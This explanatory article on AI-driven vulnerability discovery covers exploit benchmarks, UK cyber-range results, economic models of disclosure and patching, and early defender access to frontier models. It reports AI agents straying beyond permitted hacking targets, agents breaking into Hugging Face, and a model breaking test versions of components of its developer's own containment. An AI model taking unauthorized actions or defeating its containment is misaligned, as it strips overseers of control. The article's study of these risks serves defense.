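# AI vulnerability discovery: its value to defenders, its misuse by attackers, and its part in loss of control

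## What is AI vulnerability discovery, and how good has it become?

AI vulnerability discovery is the use of artificial intelligence to find vulnerabilities, or flaws, in software that let someone make a program do what its owner does not allow. Security specialists have searched for flaws by hand for decades, with help from automatic tools that feed a program strange input and detect when it crashes. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also read a program's code and predict where it will fail, which those tools cannot do. In 2024, AI systems built for a US government competition together found little more than a third of the flaws that the organizers had planted. By late 2026, the strongest general-purpose models were finding previously unknown flaws in browsers and operating systems and turning them into working attacks, with no person directing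 the search.

### One flaw from discovery to repair

Suppose a small company makes a program called PictureBox, which hospitals use to store scanned images. Every image file begins with a number for the picture's size. PictureBox sets aside that much memory and then copies in the whole file without checking that the number is correct. If the number is too small, the file spills over into neighboring memory, where the program keeps data it needs for other work. The missing check is the vulnerability, though it does no harm as long as the number in every file is correct.

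On 2 March a researcher notices the missing check and builds a file that crashes PictureBox. The crash proves that the flaw is real, but it doesn't give anyone control of the hospital's computer. That would take an exploit, which is code or a sequence of steps that uses a vulnerability to achieve an effect, such as copying the patients' scans. Getting from a crash to an exploit can be most of the work. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI systems on this step, describes it as hard even for human researchers after decades of practice.

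At this point the flaw is a zero-day, a vulnerability that its maker has no fix for, in this case because the company doesn't know about it. The researcher tells the company privately and gives it sixty days before she publishes any details. This is called coordinated disclosure. Someone else might find the same flaw in the meantime (called rediscovery), possibly without her or the company hearing of it. On 1 May the company releases a patch, a small change to the program that adds the missing check. The flaw also receives a CVE, an entry in the international public list of known vulnerabilities, so that everyone can refer to it by the same number.

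From 1 May the flaw is an n-day, meaning that it is public and has a patch, but attackers can still exploit it on machines where the patch hasn't been installed. One hospital installs the patch after three days and another after three weeks. This delay is called the patch window.

AI systems now work at several points on this timeline. They find the missing check, build the file that triggers the crash, turn it into an exploit, and write the patch. Researchers mostly test these tasks separately, and a good score on one is weak evidence of ability at the others.

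### How an AI agent searches

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop. The model proposes an action, the surrounding software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose its next action. An agent searching for flaws uses much the same tools as a human researcher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the company's Astra model in September, describes giving the model a goal, the target's source code and working copies of the program. The model also had debuggers, which pause a running program and show its memory, and disassemblers, which turn machine code into a readable form. Human experts monitored the work for safety and validated the results, but OpenAI barred them from offering ideas.

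An agent working on PictureBox would start with the code that handles files from outside, because an attacker can choose what those files contain. It would notice that the program uses the stated size without checking it, and guess that a false size causes an overflow. It would then write a file with a false size and run the program on it. If the program failed, the agent would repeat the run on a clean copy, check that the suspected line caused the failure, and write a report with the file attached. Many guesses are wrong. For example, another part of the code may have already checked the size, in which case the agent goes back to reading the code and takes that check into account.

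Fuzzing, the older automatic method, finds flaws without reading the code. A fuzzer sends a program enormous numbers of altered inputs and records which ones crash it. Agents can use both methods. Wang and colleagues saw a few agents conclude that the flaw they had been given wasn't useful and start fuzzing for another.

A memory error like the one in PictureBox is the easiest kind of vulnerability to confirm without a person. Developers can build a program with a sanitizer, which adds checks that stop the program at the first forbidden use of memory. The agent only has to see whether the sanitizer stops the program, and doesn't need to know what PictureBox is for. Wang and colleagues had to remove the sanitizer from their test programs, because a program that halts at the first violation can't be exploited. The organizers of the 2025 competition also used crashes as evidence. Trail of Bits'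 *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* describes a "proof of vulnerability" as input data that reproduces a crash.

PictureBox could also have a different kind of flaw, a missing permission check that lets any nurse with a login open the scans of any patient in the hospital. The program wouldn't crash, because it would be running as written when it returned the picture. To recognize the flaw, a checker has to know that nurses on one ward may not see another ward's patients, and that rule may exist only in a policy document or in an administrator's head. AI systems can find flaws of this kind. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular's account of its tests for OpenAI, reports that the model discovered that an app with permission to read text messages on an up-to-date phone could also change or delete them. The model tried the idea on its own message databases before touching the target.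 But the phone's permission system had a written rule that permission to read does not include permission to write, and many business programs have no such rule for a machine to test against. Published scores therefore probably overstate somewhat how well AI systems find flaws, because the people who build tests prefer flaws that a machine can grade.

Results also depend heavily on the software around the model, which developers call a scaffold or harness. It can run many helper agents in parallel, and OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 of these "subagents". It can also combine models, which helps because different models succeed on different flaws. In the ExploitGym tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit 56 of the flaws, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the only one to exploit another 26. Together, the models produced exploits for 239 flaws, though some had six hours instead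 of two. The best single model produced exploits for 157 in two hours.

A good harness also has a separate checker to review what the searcher finds. GPT-5.5 broke into 210 of the ExploitGym targets, but in 90 cases it used a different flaw from the one it had been given. A pass-or-fail result did not show which flaw it had used, so Wang and colleagues had other AI agents read the full record of each run. Two of the researchers also judged 58 runs by hand. One checking agent agreed with them on all 58, and another agreed on 56. OpenAI had a similar problem with a different benchmark, where the automatic grader could not reliably identify the code that had caused a crash, so OpenAI added an agent that tests whether fixing the suspected code stops the crash.

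None of this replaces a capable model. Given six hours, Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, produced about 15 exploits in the first half hour and almost none after that. Mythos Preview, using the same agent software, was still producing new exploits when the time ran out.

### From planted flaws to real ones

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a competition called the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and patch flaws in real open-source programs with no human help. The organizers planted flaws in the code so they would know how many there were to find. At the semifinal, the systems found 22 of the 59 planted flaws and patched 15, and they also found one genuine bug in SQLite3, a database program (DARPA, 2024). A year later, the seven finalists found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge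 marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

The teams found 86 percent of the 63 flaws planted for the final. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reported 77 percent because DARPA had first announced 70 planted flaws, which it later corrected to 63. The teams patched 43 flaws, or 68 percent of those planted and 80 percent of those they found. The totals for flaws found and patched combine the work of seven systems, so they overstate what any one system could do.

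Teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch and spent about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. The program's manager, Andrew Carney, attributed the results to combining language models with traditional program analysis, which fits the pattern of a system's performance depending in good part on its harness.

ExploitGym, published in May 2026, tests the later and harder job of exploiting flaws. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent receives a real, already known flaw and an input that triggers it, and must write an exploit that runs unauthorized code on the target. The flaws come from 161 ordinary open-source projects, from V8 (the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' scripts) and from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. With two hours per task, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120. GPT-5.4 was next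 with 54, and no other model succeeded on more than 15.

Those runs had standard defenses switched off, such as the random placement of code in memory, which keeps an attacker from knowing where anything is. When Wang and colleagues turned the defenses on and repeated the successful tasks, 45 of Mythos Preview's 157 exploits still worked, as did 21 of GPT-5.5's 120. Defenses that long predate these models thus stopped most of the attacks, though they stopped a smaller share of those by Mythos Preview, the strongest model. The companies' own safeguards were also off. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 completed no exploits.

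OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the first of its models to reach the level of cybersecurity risk that the company calls Critical. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 42.4 percent on ExploitGym, compared with 30.3 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.4 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The 42.4 percent is not directly comparable with Mythos Preview's 17 percent (157 of 898 tasks), because OpenAI used a revised version of the test with 869 tasks and limited how much text the model could produce instead of how much time it could take.

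Another weakness of tests built on old flaws is that a model may have read about the flaws in training. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known V8 flaws, but OpenAI suspects that the figure is inflated. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded with a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore assembled a new set from flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra's score dropped to 39.0 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 78.5 to 5.5 percent. The gap between the two models is, if anything, clearer on flaws that neither could have memorized.

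A model that is given a known flaw has not discovered anything. Irregular's FrontierCyber test comes closer to testing discovery, because the model gets real software or hardware and a security objective, with no planted flaw and no prepared route. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra did better on the challenges Irregular had predicted would be "Hard" (39 percent) than on the "Medium" ones (30 percent), which suggests that people are not yet good at predicting what such a model will find difficult. Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no success against a fully hardened target (one with all its protective measures in place).

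OpenAI's own experts report stronger results. In their lab, Astra found several unknown flaws in a widely used browser and after 29 hours had an exploit for a copy that lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. Astra also broke a hardened operating-system kernel within 12 hours. The experts then had the model write reports and patches, and disclosed the flaws to the makers. These results are hard to reconcile with Irregular's. The two organizations may mean different things by "hardened," or the 64 subagents and the long running time may explain the difference. Neither organization names its targets, which is reasonable because the flaws may still be unpatched, but it means outsiders cannot yet tell why the results differ.

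### Attacks on simulated networks

An attacker who has broken into one program usually still has to move from machine to machine, collecting passwords and access rights on the way. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, tests whether models can do this on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model may attack freely. One range, "The Last Ones," has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps across all attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and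 GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

That network had no security staff or defensive tools, and a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. In a well-run company, an analyst who sees an alert can cut off the affected machine, which can end the attack. AISI therefore claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access.

AISI also uses a set of shorter tasks to estimate how fast models are improving. It measures the longest tasks, in expert working time, that a model can complete at least 80 percent of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too. It is unclear by how much, because the set can no longer measure the strongest models. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos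 Preview completed all six every time.

AISI responded by spending five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It planted no route through the range. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the best result on The Last Ones according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, failed every attempt. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range twelve times out of twelve. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

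Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models started with access to the network but no password, and had to gain administrative control of the research department's systems. AISI told them nothing else. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. This is the search procedure described above, applied to a whole network instead of a single program.

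Zero Energy's machines had automated protection, but the company had no security team and no human or AI to respond to an intrusion. AISI also had to leave some Windows protections off for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake in the range gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most companies now rely on. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team.

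The scores can also understate what the models can do. Better harnesses, larger budgets or a human adviser could all improve the results, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling." Many real networks are also more poorly maintained than Zero Energy. Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely," that the newest models could already compromise some British company networks on their own. The largest unknown is probably how well the models would do against a competent security team, since the scores only measure attacks that nobody was trying to stop.

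### Three questions about one skill

A defender could run a model like GPT-6.2 Astra against its own network for a few hundred dollars and fix the vulnerabilities it found. A criminal with the same access could run it against someone else's network. A model might also attack a network without being told to. The technical work would be much the same in all three cases, so the debate about this skill involves a separate question for each.

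One question is whether the skill helps defenders, the people who write, maintain and run software, to close flaws before anyone exploits them. Anthropic expects that it will, and has given selected organizations early access to Mythos Preview under the name Project Glasswing. A second is whether the skill helps malicious people, from lone criminals to state intelligence services. Harm that people direct an AI system to cause is called misuse. The third is whether the skill extends what a misaligned system can do. A misaligned system is one that pursues aims, or uses means, that its developer and user did not intend. OpenAI's system card for Astra names both misuse and misalignment as possible sources of harmful cyber actions.

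A misaligned AI system can take an unauthorized action without causing a loss of control. An unauthorized action is a step the system takes outside the limits set for it, whether or not people later stop it. OpenAI tests for such steps by giving a model a difficult or impossible hacking task and watching whether it strays beyond its permitted target. The company devised the test after its own agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol strayed 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI later added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Loss of control is a much larger problem, in which an AI system operates outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. A model that attacks the wrong target during a test has not reached that point, because the people running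 the test can still switch it off.

Skill at finding flaws also matters for loss of control, because the barriers that contain an AI system are software. OpenAI built 22 targets inspired by components of its own internal systems, almost all with flaws that their makers did not yet know about. GPT-5.6 Sol broke one and Astra broke ten. OpenAI says its security does not depend on these components, because further layers of containment surround them.

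## When does finding a flaw make software safer?

Defenders usually search software for flaws so that they can find them before attackers do. The security researcher Eric Rescorla tested this reasoning against several years of records in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) and could not confirm it. A flaw that nobody knows about does no harm, but once a fix is published, any attacker can use it to locate the flaw. On Rescorla's analysis, searching makes users safer only if the software has few enough flaws that removing one matters, and if attackers are likely to find the same flaws as defenders. If they are not, defenders publicize flaws that would have stayed hidden.

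The two conditions are related, because if a program has an enormous number of flaws and people find them at random, two people will rarely find the same one. AI systems can search far more code than people could in 2004, so they could change whether each condition is met.

### The cost of publishing a fix

Rescorla compared two histories of the same flaw. In one, a well-meaning researcher reports the flaw and the software's maker publishes a fix. Attackers then learn about the flaw and break into machines whose owners haven't installed the fix. In the other, an attacker finds the flaw first and exploits it secretly until a defender notices. The maker then publishes a fix, and the same harm follows as in the first history, in addition to the harm from the secret attacks.

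Now take the researcher who found the missing check in PictureBox, the invented hospital program from the previous section. If she reports it, the hospitals will bear the public cost. If she keeps quiet and no attacker ever finds the flaw, they bear no cost at all. If she keeps quiet and an attacker does find it, they bear both costs. Writing p for the chance that an attacker finds it, reporting reduces the expected harm only if:

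p × (private cost + public cost) > public cost

If the two costs are equal, p has to be above 50 percent, but if the private cost is three times the public cost, p only has to be above 25 percent.

To estimate p, Rescorla needed to know how many flaws a typical program has. If searchers are depleting a program's flaws, they should find fewer as it ages, so he looked for that slowdown in ICAT, a public database of flaws. The rate of discovery did not clearly decline in the four operating systems he examined. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a significant decline. His most favorable estimate was that half of a program's flaws would still be undiscovered after about 2.5 years, but the data were also consistent with no depletion.

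Even if attackers eventually find every flaw, delay has some value, because most people would rather suffer a given harm later than now. Economists express this preference as an annual discount rate. Rescorla calculated that waiting reduced the expected harm to 89 percent of its present value at a rate of 3 percent, and to 66 percent at a rate of 12 percent. Reporting a flaw would then be worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker caused at least 12 to 52 percent more harm than discovery by a researcher. He doubted that the difference was so large, since heavy use of a secret flaw tends to reveal it.

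Rescorla admitted that his data were poor and claimed only that they showed no benefit large enough to justify the effort of finding flaws. He suggested moving some of that effort into faster patching. Automatic updates would reduce the harm from attacks that follow disclosure, so reporting flaws would look better by his own formula.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Thor Lancelot Simon immediately disputed Rescorla's low estimate of p, replying on a mailing list that, in his long experience, other people were likely to find the same bugs he did. In the same thread, also titled *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla (2004) called the extent of rediscovery an open question that had not been studied enough.

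In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment (2005) tried to measure how often people independently find the same flaw. Microsoft's security bulletins sometimes credited several people with reporting the same flaw, and Ozment used published reports and emails to confirm that they had worked independently. Of the 182 flaws with a credited finder from 2002 to 2004, 14 (7.7 percent) had two or three independent finders. Microsoft received two reports of one flaw nine days apart, and three separate reports of another within about two months.

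The true rate of rediscovery is probably higher. Microsoft usually produced a patch in less than three months, and once a patch is out, nobody has a reason to report the flaw again. The company may also have left out some later finders. Ozment concluded that rediscovery is too common to ignore and that searching for flaws may be socially useful after all.

Ozment's figure doesn't settle the argument, though. With p at 7.7 percent, Rescorla's formula favors reporting only if private attacks do at least about twelve times as much damage as public ones. But the figure covers only the few months in which Microsoft was preparing a patch. If 7.7 percent were the rate for every three months, the chance of rediscovery within a year would be about 27 percent. That estimate is probably too high, because people tend to rediscover the easiest flaws soonest. A larger problem is that everyone Ozment counted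 had reported their flaws to Microsoft. Attackers who found the same flaws would have kept quiet, so his count doesn't measure how often attackers and defenders find the same flaws, which is the overlap that matters most.

Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* describes a later estimate of that overlap, from a model by the security researcher Katie Moussouris. In the model, attackers and defenders share 9 percent of the flaws they know about in young software but only 0.8 percent in mature products. If the estimate for mature products is right, defenders who remove flaws one at a time eliminate very few of the flaws attackers have. Moussouris argued that better search tools would reduce the attackers' stock faster than paying people to report individual flaws. Her percentages come from a model, not a count of real flaws, so they are weaker evidence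 than Ozment's.

Ozment also suggested several reasons why people find the same flaws. They use similar tools, and the part of a program that matters for security may be small. When someone discovers a new type of mistake, others look for more examples. Between August and October 2004, for instance, researchers published 22 flaws in the software libraries that programs use to handle images. Searches like these are far from random, which makes p higher than Rescorla's method implies.

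AI could raise it further. Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits* (2026), expects attackers and defenders who review the same code with the same model to find many of the same flaws. He calls this an intuition, and it may not always hold. Attackers already favor code that defenders are known not to have fuzzed, and they could direct AI at such code too. They might also use a different model. In the ExploitGym tests described earlier, the leading models each exploited dozens of flaws that no other model did, although those tests measured exploitation, not discovery.

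There is better evidence on whether defenders can find nearly all the flaws in a piece of software. Ozment also studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers emphasize security, and found signs that its flaws were running out. When he and Stuart Schechter later repeated the analysis with more data, they found that the decline started later and was slower than he had first estimated, but reports of flaws in the system's old code still fell over time. Chauvin guesses that Claude Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and methods, found 70 to 80 percent of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. If so, no later model will find as many old flaws in that code. He acknowledges that other experts could reasonably disagree, because each new model may find subtler flaws than the last.

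### Why more searching can help attackers first

AI makes it easier for both attackers and defenders to search for software flaws. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) studies what happens when both search harder at the same time. The offense-defense balance is how much attackers must spend to succeed relative to what defenders must spend to stop them. Many earlier writers assumed this ratio was fixed, so that an attacker who needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defense would need $6 million to overcome $2 million.

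Garfinkel and Dafoe let the ratio change with the amount spent. They write the attacker's expected success as a function F(A, D) of the attacker's investment, A, and the defender's investment, D. For each D, they find the smallest A that gives the attacker a chosen level of success, then divide D by that A. A larger ratio means an easier attack. If the ratio rises as D grows, more investment favors offense, and if it falls, more investment favors defense.

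Their simplest illustration is a wall along a border. A wall that covers half the border is of little use, because the attacker can walk around it. A wall twice as long closes the border, so it is much more than twice as effective. In their model of software, extra searching at first helps attackers find flaws that defenders have missed. Once defenders search thoroughly enough, attackers have few flaws left to exploit. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains the underlying asymmetry, which is that the defender has to find every flaw, while an attacker can use any flaw the defender has missed.

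A calculation with invented numbers shows the same pattern. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side has the same chance of finding each one, and defenders immediately fix everything they find. Attackers can then use only the flaws that they find and defenders miss.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws that only attackers have found | Chance that attackers have at least one |
|---|---|---|
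| 5% | about 5 | 99% |
| 50% | 25 | nearly 100% |
| 95% | about 5 | 99% |
| 99% | about 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | about 0.1 | 10% |

The attackers' stock of flaws grows until each side finds half of all flaws, then shrinks. But an attacker may need only one flaw, and even when both sides find 95 percent, attackers are almost certain to have one. Defenders therefore have to find very nearly all the flaws to keep attackers out, which is much harder than finding the 70 to 80 percent in Chauvin's guess. Several layers of protection can help by forcing an attacker to find several flaws.

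Chauvin describes the same shift as a move from sparse to dense searching. Human experts were so scarce that each side covered a small part of the code, and their findings rarely overlapped. AI lets defenders examine nearly all of it. Defenders reach the favorable end of the table only if the number of flaws is limited, their spending keeps up with attackers', and they fix what they find. Garfinkel and Dafoe present their models as idealized and don't expect the pattern in every kind of conflict. For example, they think it's unlikely to hold for missile defense.

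### A race between a fix and an attack

Fixes take time, and the delay can matter more than who finds the flaw first. In this example with invented numbers, a hospital runs PictureBox, which has one flaw. Defenders find it at a rate d of 0.3 a year, so they would take a little over three years on average if they searched alone. Attackers find it at a rate a of 0.1 a year, so they would take ten years on average. After defenders find it, the company has to write a fix and the hospital has to install it, which together take a delay L of 0.25 years, or three months.

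For the fix to arrive in time, defenders must find the flaw first, which has a chance of d/(d + a), or 75 percent. Attackers must then fail to find it during the delay, which has a chance of e^(−aL), or 97.5 percent. The chance that the fix arrives first is the product:

d/(d + a) × e^(−aL)

| Situation | d (per year) | a (per year) | L (years) | Chance that the fix arrives first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
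| Starting point | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 73% |
| Both sides search ten times faster | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 58% |
| Both search ten times faster and the delay is ten times shorter | 3 | 1 | 0.025 | 73% |
| Only defenders search ten times faster | 3 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 94% |
| News of the flaw helps attackers during the delay | 0.3 | 0.1, then 4 | 0.25 | 28% |

If AI speeds up both sides equally, defenders are still as likely as before to find the flaw first. But attackers can search ten times as much while the hospital waits for the fix, so the hospital is worse off unless the delay shrinks too. Giving a model only to defenders leaves the hospital better off, which is the basic argument for staged access (giving a capability to vetted defenders before, or instead of, the public).

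The last row of the table has the largest effect. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what a patch changed, which is much easier than searching all of the code. The 28 percent figure is calculated as if attackers could do this for the whole three months. It is somewhat pessimistic, because the company would spend part of that time writing the patch in private.

We can use the same numbers to answer Rescorla's original question for this hospital. If it uses PictureBox for another five years and defenders never find the flaw, attackers have a 39 percent chance of finding it. If defenders find it today and the news spreads at once, attackers have a 63 percent chance of exploiting it before the hospital installs the fix three months later, so the discovery makes the hospital less safe. If the hospital installs the fix within a week, the attackers' chance falls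 to 7 percent, and the discovery makes the hospital much safer.

With these rates, the break-even delay is about six and a half weeks. It would be longer if the comparison counted the harm that finding the flaw can prevent, since an attacker with a secret flaw may exploit it for months before anyone can respond. Many organizations would still take too long to fix the flaw. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) cites Verizon's finding that organizations fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws on a list of those under active attack in 2025, down from 38 percent a year earlier.

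A company can avoid the race by finding the flaw before it releases the program. No hospital is running the faulty version yet, so a patch gives attackers nothing to exploit. Chauvin expects AI to help defenders most at this stage. But much of the current work finds old flaws in software that people already use, and every fix starts a new race. Searching before release helps only if the company fixes what it finds. Sistany argues that companies tend to put off the most expensive repairs, which are often expensive because the mistake runs through the program's whole design. Being so widespread also often makes these flaws valuable to attackers.

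### When the flaws and the attackers change

The race involves only one flaw, and attackers search for it at a steady rate whatever the defenders do. Three models published in 2026 relax these assumptions, and their results differ sharply.

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models software whose programmers keep adding hidden flaws. Flaws that are found join a repair queue, which a limited staff works through. If confirmed flaws arrive faster than the staff can fix them, the queue grows and urgent repairs wait behind minor ones. When Faghani simulated a network of 260 connected systems and sped up discovery by as much as ten times, queues grew longer and break-ins increased.

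The second result depends heavily on the assumption that only known, unrepaired flaws can lead to a break-in. In the model, a hidden flaw is harmless until the defenders find it themselves, so a company that never looked for flaws would be perfectly safe. In Rescorla's terms, Faghani has set p to zero, so it is no surprise that finding flaws does harm. The point about queues is sounder, because a team that finds more flaws than it can fix has a problem under any assumption about attackers. The overload may be temporary, because over the long run searchers can't find more flaws than programmers add. Faster searching should therefore produce a surge of old flaws followed by a steadier flow of new ones.

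Faghani also compared two remedies in a network where a few systems connect to very many others, with discovery eight times faster than normal. Doubling repair capacity brought his risk score to 0.66. Weakening the connections between systems by 60 percent, so that a break-in spreads less easily, brought it only to 0.83. Using both remedies gave the lowest score, 0.62. He writes in his summary that weakening connections can work better than faster repair in such networks, but in these results faster repair worked better.

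New code also affects whether defenders can ever close every hole. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove that repeated testing eventually closes every hole in a fixed, finite set. The proof assumes that each remaining hole keeps some minimum chance of being found, that repairs work, and that later updates don't undo them. If the set grows without limit, defenders still close each particular hole eventually, but others may always remain open. The proof concerns ways of attacking AI systems, such as malicious instructions hidden in a document, but the same reasoning applies to other software if those assumptions hold.

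Defenders gain more when one repair removes a whole family of related flaws. Suppose there are 100 flaws in ten families of ten, and each test hits one of the 100 at random. Fixing all of them one by one takes about 519 tests on average. If every repair closes a whole family, it takes about 29. Rescorla's first condition is therefore easier to meet when programmers can remove the cause of a type of mistake instead of fixing each example.

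The number of attackers can change as well. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models a crowd of attackers working on a flaw. Each attacker attracts others at some rate, for example by sharing a tool, and exploits the flaw and leaves at a fixed rate. The crowd's growth rate is the first rate minus the second. The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if defenders' discovery rate and their spare repair capacity (the rate at which they can fix flaws minus the rate at which new ones appear) both exceed the crowd's growth rate. Otherwise, a few flaws stay open unusually long and attract so many attackers that the average becomes infinite.

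In the starting example, the crowd grows at a rate of 0.15, while defenders discover flaws at 0.25 and have spare repair capacity of 0.20. The average flaw is exploited 34 times. Cosandal and colleagues then let AI double the abilities of both sides. Spare repair capacity rises to 1.20, but discovery rises only to 0.50 while the crowd's growth rises to 0.55. The average number of exploits becomes unlimited.

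This result depends on which rates AI leaves unchanged. Cosandal and colleagues doubled the rate at which attackers arrive (from 0.4 to 0.8) but held the rate at which they finish and leave at 0.25, so the crowd grew more than three times as fast. If attackers also finished twice as fast, the same formula would give about 7 exploits per flaw, far fewer than the original 34. If new flaws appeared twice as fast too, the answer would be 34 again, because everything would happen at double speed. In the model, attacks also never alert the defenders, whereas Rescorla expected heavy exploitation to reveal a flaw quickly. In a second version, where attackers gradually lose interest, the average always stays finite. The sounder lesson is that defenders have to speed up both discovery and repair, since the slower of the two sets the limit.

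Attackers may also decide that a target isn't worth the effort. Majumdar and Chavan model this as a game in which the defender invests first and the attacker, having seen the investment, chooses how hard to search. The attacker's chance of finding a flaw first has the same form as in the PictureBox race. A successful attacker profits only until the defender repairs the damage, so both discovery before a break-in and repair after it reduce the reward. The attacker gives up when:

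discovery rate × repair rate ≥ value of access × attacker's search productivity ÷ cost of searching

In their example, the right-hand side equals 4. A defender with both rates at 1 suffers a break-in half the time, while one with both at 2 suffers none. AI that made discovery, repair and the attacker's searching all ten times faster would favor the defender. The defender's two rates multiply, so the left-hand side would rise a hundredfold, while the right-hand side would rise only tenfold. That advantage would disappear if AI also cut the cost of each unit of the attacker's effort to a tenth.

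Deterrence can also cost more than the harm it prevents, and in many of the modeled cases the defender's best choice is to accept some attacks. The model's results are optimistic mostly because its attacker can see how good the defenses are and pays for the whole search in advance. Few companies publish how quickly they find and repair flaws, so a real attacker may search anyway and discover how good the defenses are by trying. A criminal who runs the same automated search against thousands of companies can also spread the cost over all of them, and might continue long after the search would have stopped being worthwhile against any one company alone.

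## What have defenders gained from early access?

In the PictureBox race, the hospital did much better when only defenders could search ten times faster. Anthropic created a similar situation on 7 April 2026, when it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview and kept the model from everyone else. Defenders have clearly found and fixed many more flaws since then. It is harder to establish how much of the increase comes from the model, and whether the increase has hindered attackers.

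Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists twelve launch partners: Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software also received access, but Anthropic did not publish their names. The company promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organizations. Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks. IBM joined in May, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries would join, including suppliers of power, water and health care.

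Anthropic's first examples were old flaws. One had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Ozment had found signs that OpenBSD's flaws were running out, but a model still found this one after decades of careful human review. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the flaw.

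### What Anthropic counted in May

Anthropic's update of 22 May, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws an outsider had checked.

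Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and it had reviewers check part of what the model found there.

| Findings in open-source projects | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws of any severity | 23,019 |
| Candidates that the model estimated to be high or critical | 6,202 |
| High or critical candidates that reviewers assessed | 1,752 |
| Assessed candidates that were real flaws | 1,587 |
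| Assessed candidates confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |

The reviewers came from six independent security firms, and Anthropic assessed a small number of the flaws itself. The reviewers rejected 165 of the 1,752 candidates and lowered the severity of another 493, so more than a third of the model's findings were overstated. Anthropic applies the reviewers' 62 percent confirmation rate to all 6,202 candidates and expects nearly 3,900 serious flaws. That projection holds only if reviewers would confirm the remaining candidates at the same rate.

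Even the 1,094 confirmed flaws are a lot for a few months' work. The seven finalists in DARPA's competition found 18 real flaws the year before, though in a much narrower test. But by 22 May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

### Firefox and curl

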